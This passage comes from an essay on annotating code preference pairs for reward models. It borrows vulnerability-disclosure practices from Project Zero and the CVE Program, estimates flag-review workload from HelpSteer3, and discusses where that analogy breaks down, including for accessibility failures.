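6. If the tester and the reviewer disagree, a third person decides, and the dataset keeps both explanations.

The fifth step serves the same purpose as Project Zero's deadline. In an ordinary dataset, a flag that nobody reads has no effect, so the vote stands. If an unread flag holds back the pair, the team has a reason to read the flag.

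The sixth step is modeled on the CVE Program's "disputed" tag. Members of the CVE Board have debated whether a group with several perspectives should settle such disputes or the record should show both views. A dataset can do both by giving the reward model the single label it needs and keeping a record of the objection for later researchers, who may want to know about it.

HelpSteer3 can be used to estimate roughly how much work checking flags would take. Its 8,857 code comparisons contain 17,714 answers. If reviewers flagged these as often as in the earlier five-reviewer example (126 per 1,000), there would be about 2,230 flags. At ten minutes each, checking them would take one person around 370 hours, or nine weeks of full-time work. A company that hired thousands of annotators could manage that, although the true number of flags could be very different.

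The work should also get faster over time, because the team can save a reproducer and run it on every other answer to the same request, whereas a vote applies to only one pair. Once written, the malicious login test could catch the flaw in pairs where all five reviewers missed it.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Curl's developers know what their program is supposed to do, and they can settle arguments by checking its documentation. Stenberg says that behaviour the documentation describes probably isn't a vulnerability. A preference pair usually has no documentation, so a reviewer of the function that copies a language code into a header, for example, can't know whether the website's framework will block line breaks. The person who writes the request could supply the missing facts, such as who controls the input and whether the program will be public.

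The makers of a dataset also face less outside pressure than software vendors do. Anyone can test curl, publish a flaw or appeal to MITRE. If the dataset is private, nobody outside the company can see a mislabelled pair, and the reviewer who objected may have signed a confidentiality agreement. The company would have to enforce its own deadlines and appoint someone outside the annotation team to hear appeals.

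Deciding whether an unsafe default is a vulnerability often requires a judgement about design. The CVE Program says organisations should generally treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, particularly when the behaviour is surprising or an attacker can exploit it directly. They may make an exception for defaults that are widely known and consistently well documented. The program warns that these decisions may cause more disputes than others, and it added guidance on them in the August 2026 edition of its rules.

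The YAML example shows that it can be hard to say where the fault lies. The library offers both an unsafe loader and a safe one. When a feature can be used safely, the CVE rules assign the vulnerability to each program that uses it unsafely. The reviewer should therefore flag the generated program, even though the prompt had already imported the unsafe loader.

Almost all accessibility failures fall outside the CVE Program. Its definition of a vulnerability requires a weakness that someone can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a product. A sign-in button that keyboard users can't reach doesn't meet this definition because it doesn't give an attacker a way to cause that harm.

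The procedure would still suit some accessibility flags. Anyone can press the Tab key and see whether it reaches the button, so one reproducible report should be enough there too. Other problems have no such test. Suppose a chart has a text description that says "sales figures by month". A scanner would pass the page because the description exists, but a blind user might object that it contains none of the figures. A sighted reviewer can confirm what the description says, but not how much a blind user needs to know. The team would do better to ask several screen reader users and record what each was unable to do.
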